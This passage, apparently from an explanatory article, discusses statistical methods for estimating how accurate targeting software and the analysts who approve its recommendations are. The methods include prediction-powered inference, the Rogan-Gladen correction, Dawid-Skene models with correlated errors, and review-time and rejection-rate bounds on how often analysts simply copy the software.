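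The approvals contribute almost nothing to this result, though. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the margin is 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the 400 trusted labels alone, so adding 10,000 approvals makes the estimate slightly less precise. A refined version, PPI++, gives the 10,000 labels a weight between zero and full, depending on how well they track the truth. With approvals from analysts who copy 80 per cent of the time, it reduces the margin to 3.8 points, the same as adding 23 trusted labels. If the 10,000 labels were blind, it would reduce the margin to 3.1 points, the same as adding about 230 trusted labels.

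Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan and Gladen correction for large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference can be wrong when conditions differ between the small set and the large one, for example because of snow in Ukraine. Suppose the evaluator checked the 400 in summer, and in winter the software's precision drops to 0.60 and analysts approve 91.4 per cent. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the summer excess and gives 77 per cent. The Rogan and Gladen correction gives (0.914 − 0.83) / 0.14, or 60 per cent, which is correct.

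*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar tradeoff. When the mix of cases changed, the Rogan and Gladen estimate stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average, while a method that calibrated the judge's scores was off by as much as 0.14. But the calibration method's intervals were nine times narrower when the mix had not changed. The Rogan and Gladen estimate also loses its advantage if the snow changes how analysts read pictures, because their measured error rates would then be out of date too.

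### Inferring accuracy when nobody knows the truth

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when each item, such as a picture or a fact in a patient's record, has several labels but no trusted one. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer departs from them. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

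Agreement between observers who err independently is evidence of accuracy. Three people answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of any seven determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of real targets and two error rates for each person. Software and one analyst are too few, because two observers provide only three frequencies for five unknowns.

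Dawid and Skene's model assumes that observers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If they aren't, the model treats shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the software classifies half of all objects as targets and is right 80 per cent of the time. Two analysts each copy its answer 80 per cent of the time and otherwise make an independent judgement that is right 85 per cent of the time, so each is right 81 per cent of the time overall. From the three sets of answers, the model would estimate that the software is right 99.6 per cent of the time and each analyst about 94.6 per cent. These estimates are too high because the software's answers best explain the agreement among the three, so the model treats them as the truth.

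Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, drop the assumption of independence. Allowing for dependence adds unknowns, and they note that standard methods then need results from at least four tests, which are not always available. Their Bayesian approach combines the data with prior beliefs about the unknowns, so when there are too few tests, the conclusions depend partly on those beliefs.

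Later work has focused on where the dependence lies. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that researchers often can't tell whether two tests share errors, or whether they do so only among the sick or only among the healthy. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this beforehand from knowledge of how the tests work. A targeting cell has an advantage here, because the analyst is known to have seen the software's label. But the evaluator doesn't know how strongly the label influenced the analyst, and can't work that out from agreement alone if the blind readers might share the software's mistakes too.

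Researchers who combine the votes of several AI judges have the same problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reports that most extensions of Dawid and Skene's method allow for differences in skill and difficulty but still assume independent errors, and it models the dependence directly. Hossain and colleagues estimate the dependence from trusted reference labels. Random errors in these labels had little effect, since flipping between 1 and 10 per cent of them moved the average correlation between judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. That is encouraging for using blind readers' labels as the reference, provided the readers' mistakes are random and not the same as the software's.

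### Review time and rejection rate

Most systems could record, without any experiment, how long an analyst spent on each recommendation. If an analyst approves 55 per cent of recommendations within a second of opening them, before anyone could have examined the picture, the copy rate is at least about 0.55. Long times are much weaker evidence about whether the analyst checked, because the analyst may have been on the telephone, or may have looked without taking anything in, as some of Manzey's students did. Setting a minimum time would probably produce longer times without more checking.

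If analysts never reject a recommendation without looking at it, the rejection rate of 5.8 per cent means that the copy rate is at most 94.2 per cent. Together with the review times, this puts the copy rate between 55 and 94 per cent. For analysts with the usual skill, an approval's likelihood ratio is then about 1.5 at the lowest copy rate and about 1.05 at the highest. Narrowing the range further requires the blind rejection rate.

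Both figures are more useful for noticing changes. If the median review time falls from 40 seconds to 10 and the rejection rate halves in the same month, the software may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking. That is a good time to order a blind re-read. The ICO also advises organisations to log reviewers' overrides and the considerations behind their final decisions. An evaluator could use these records to leave out rejections unrelated to identification, which would otherwise make the copy rate look lower than it is.
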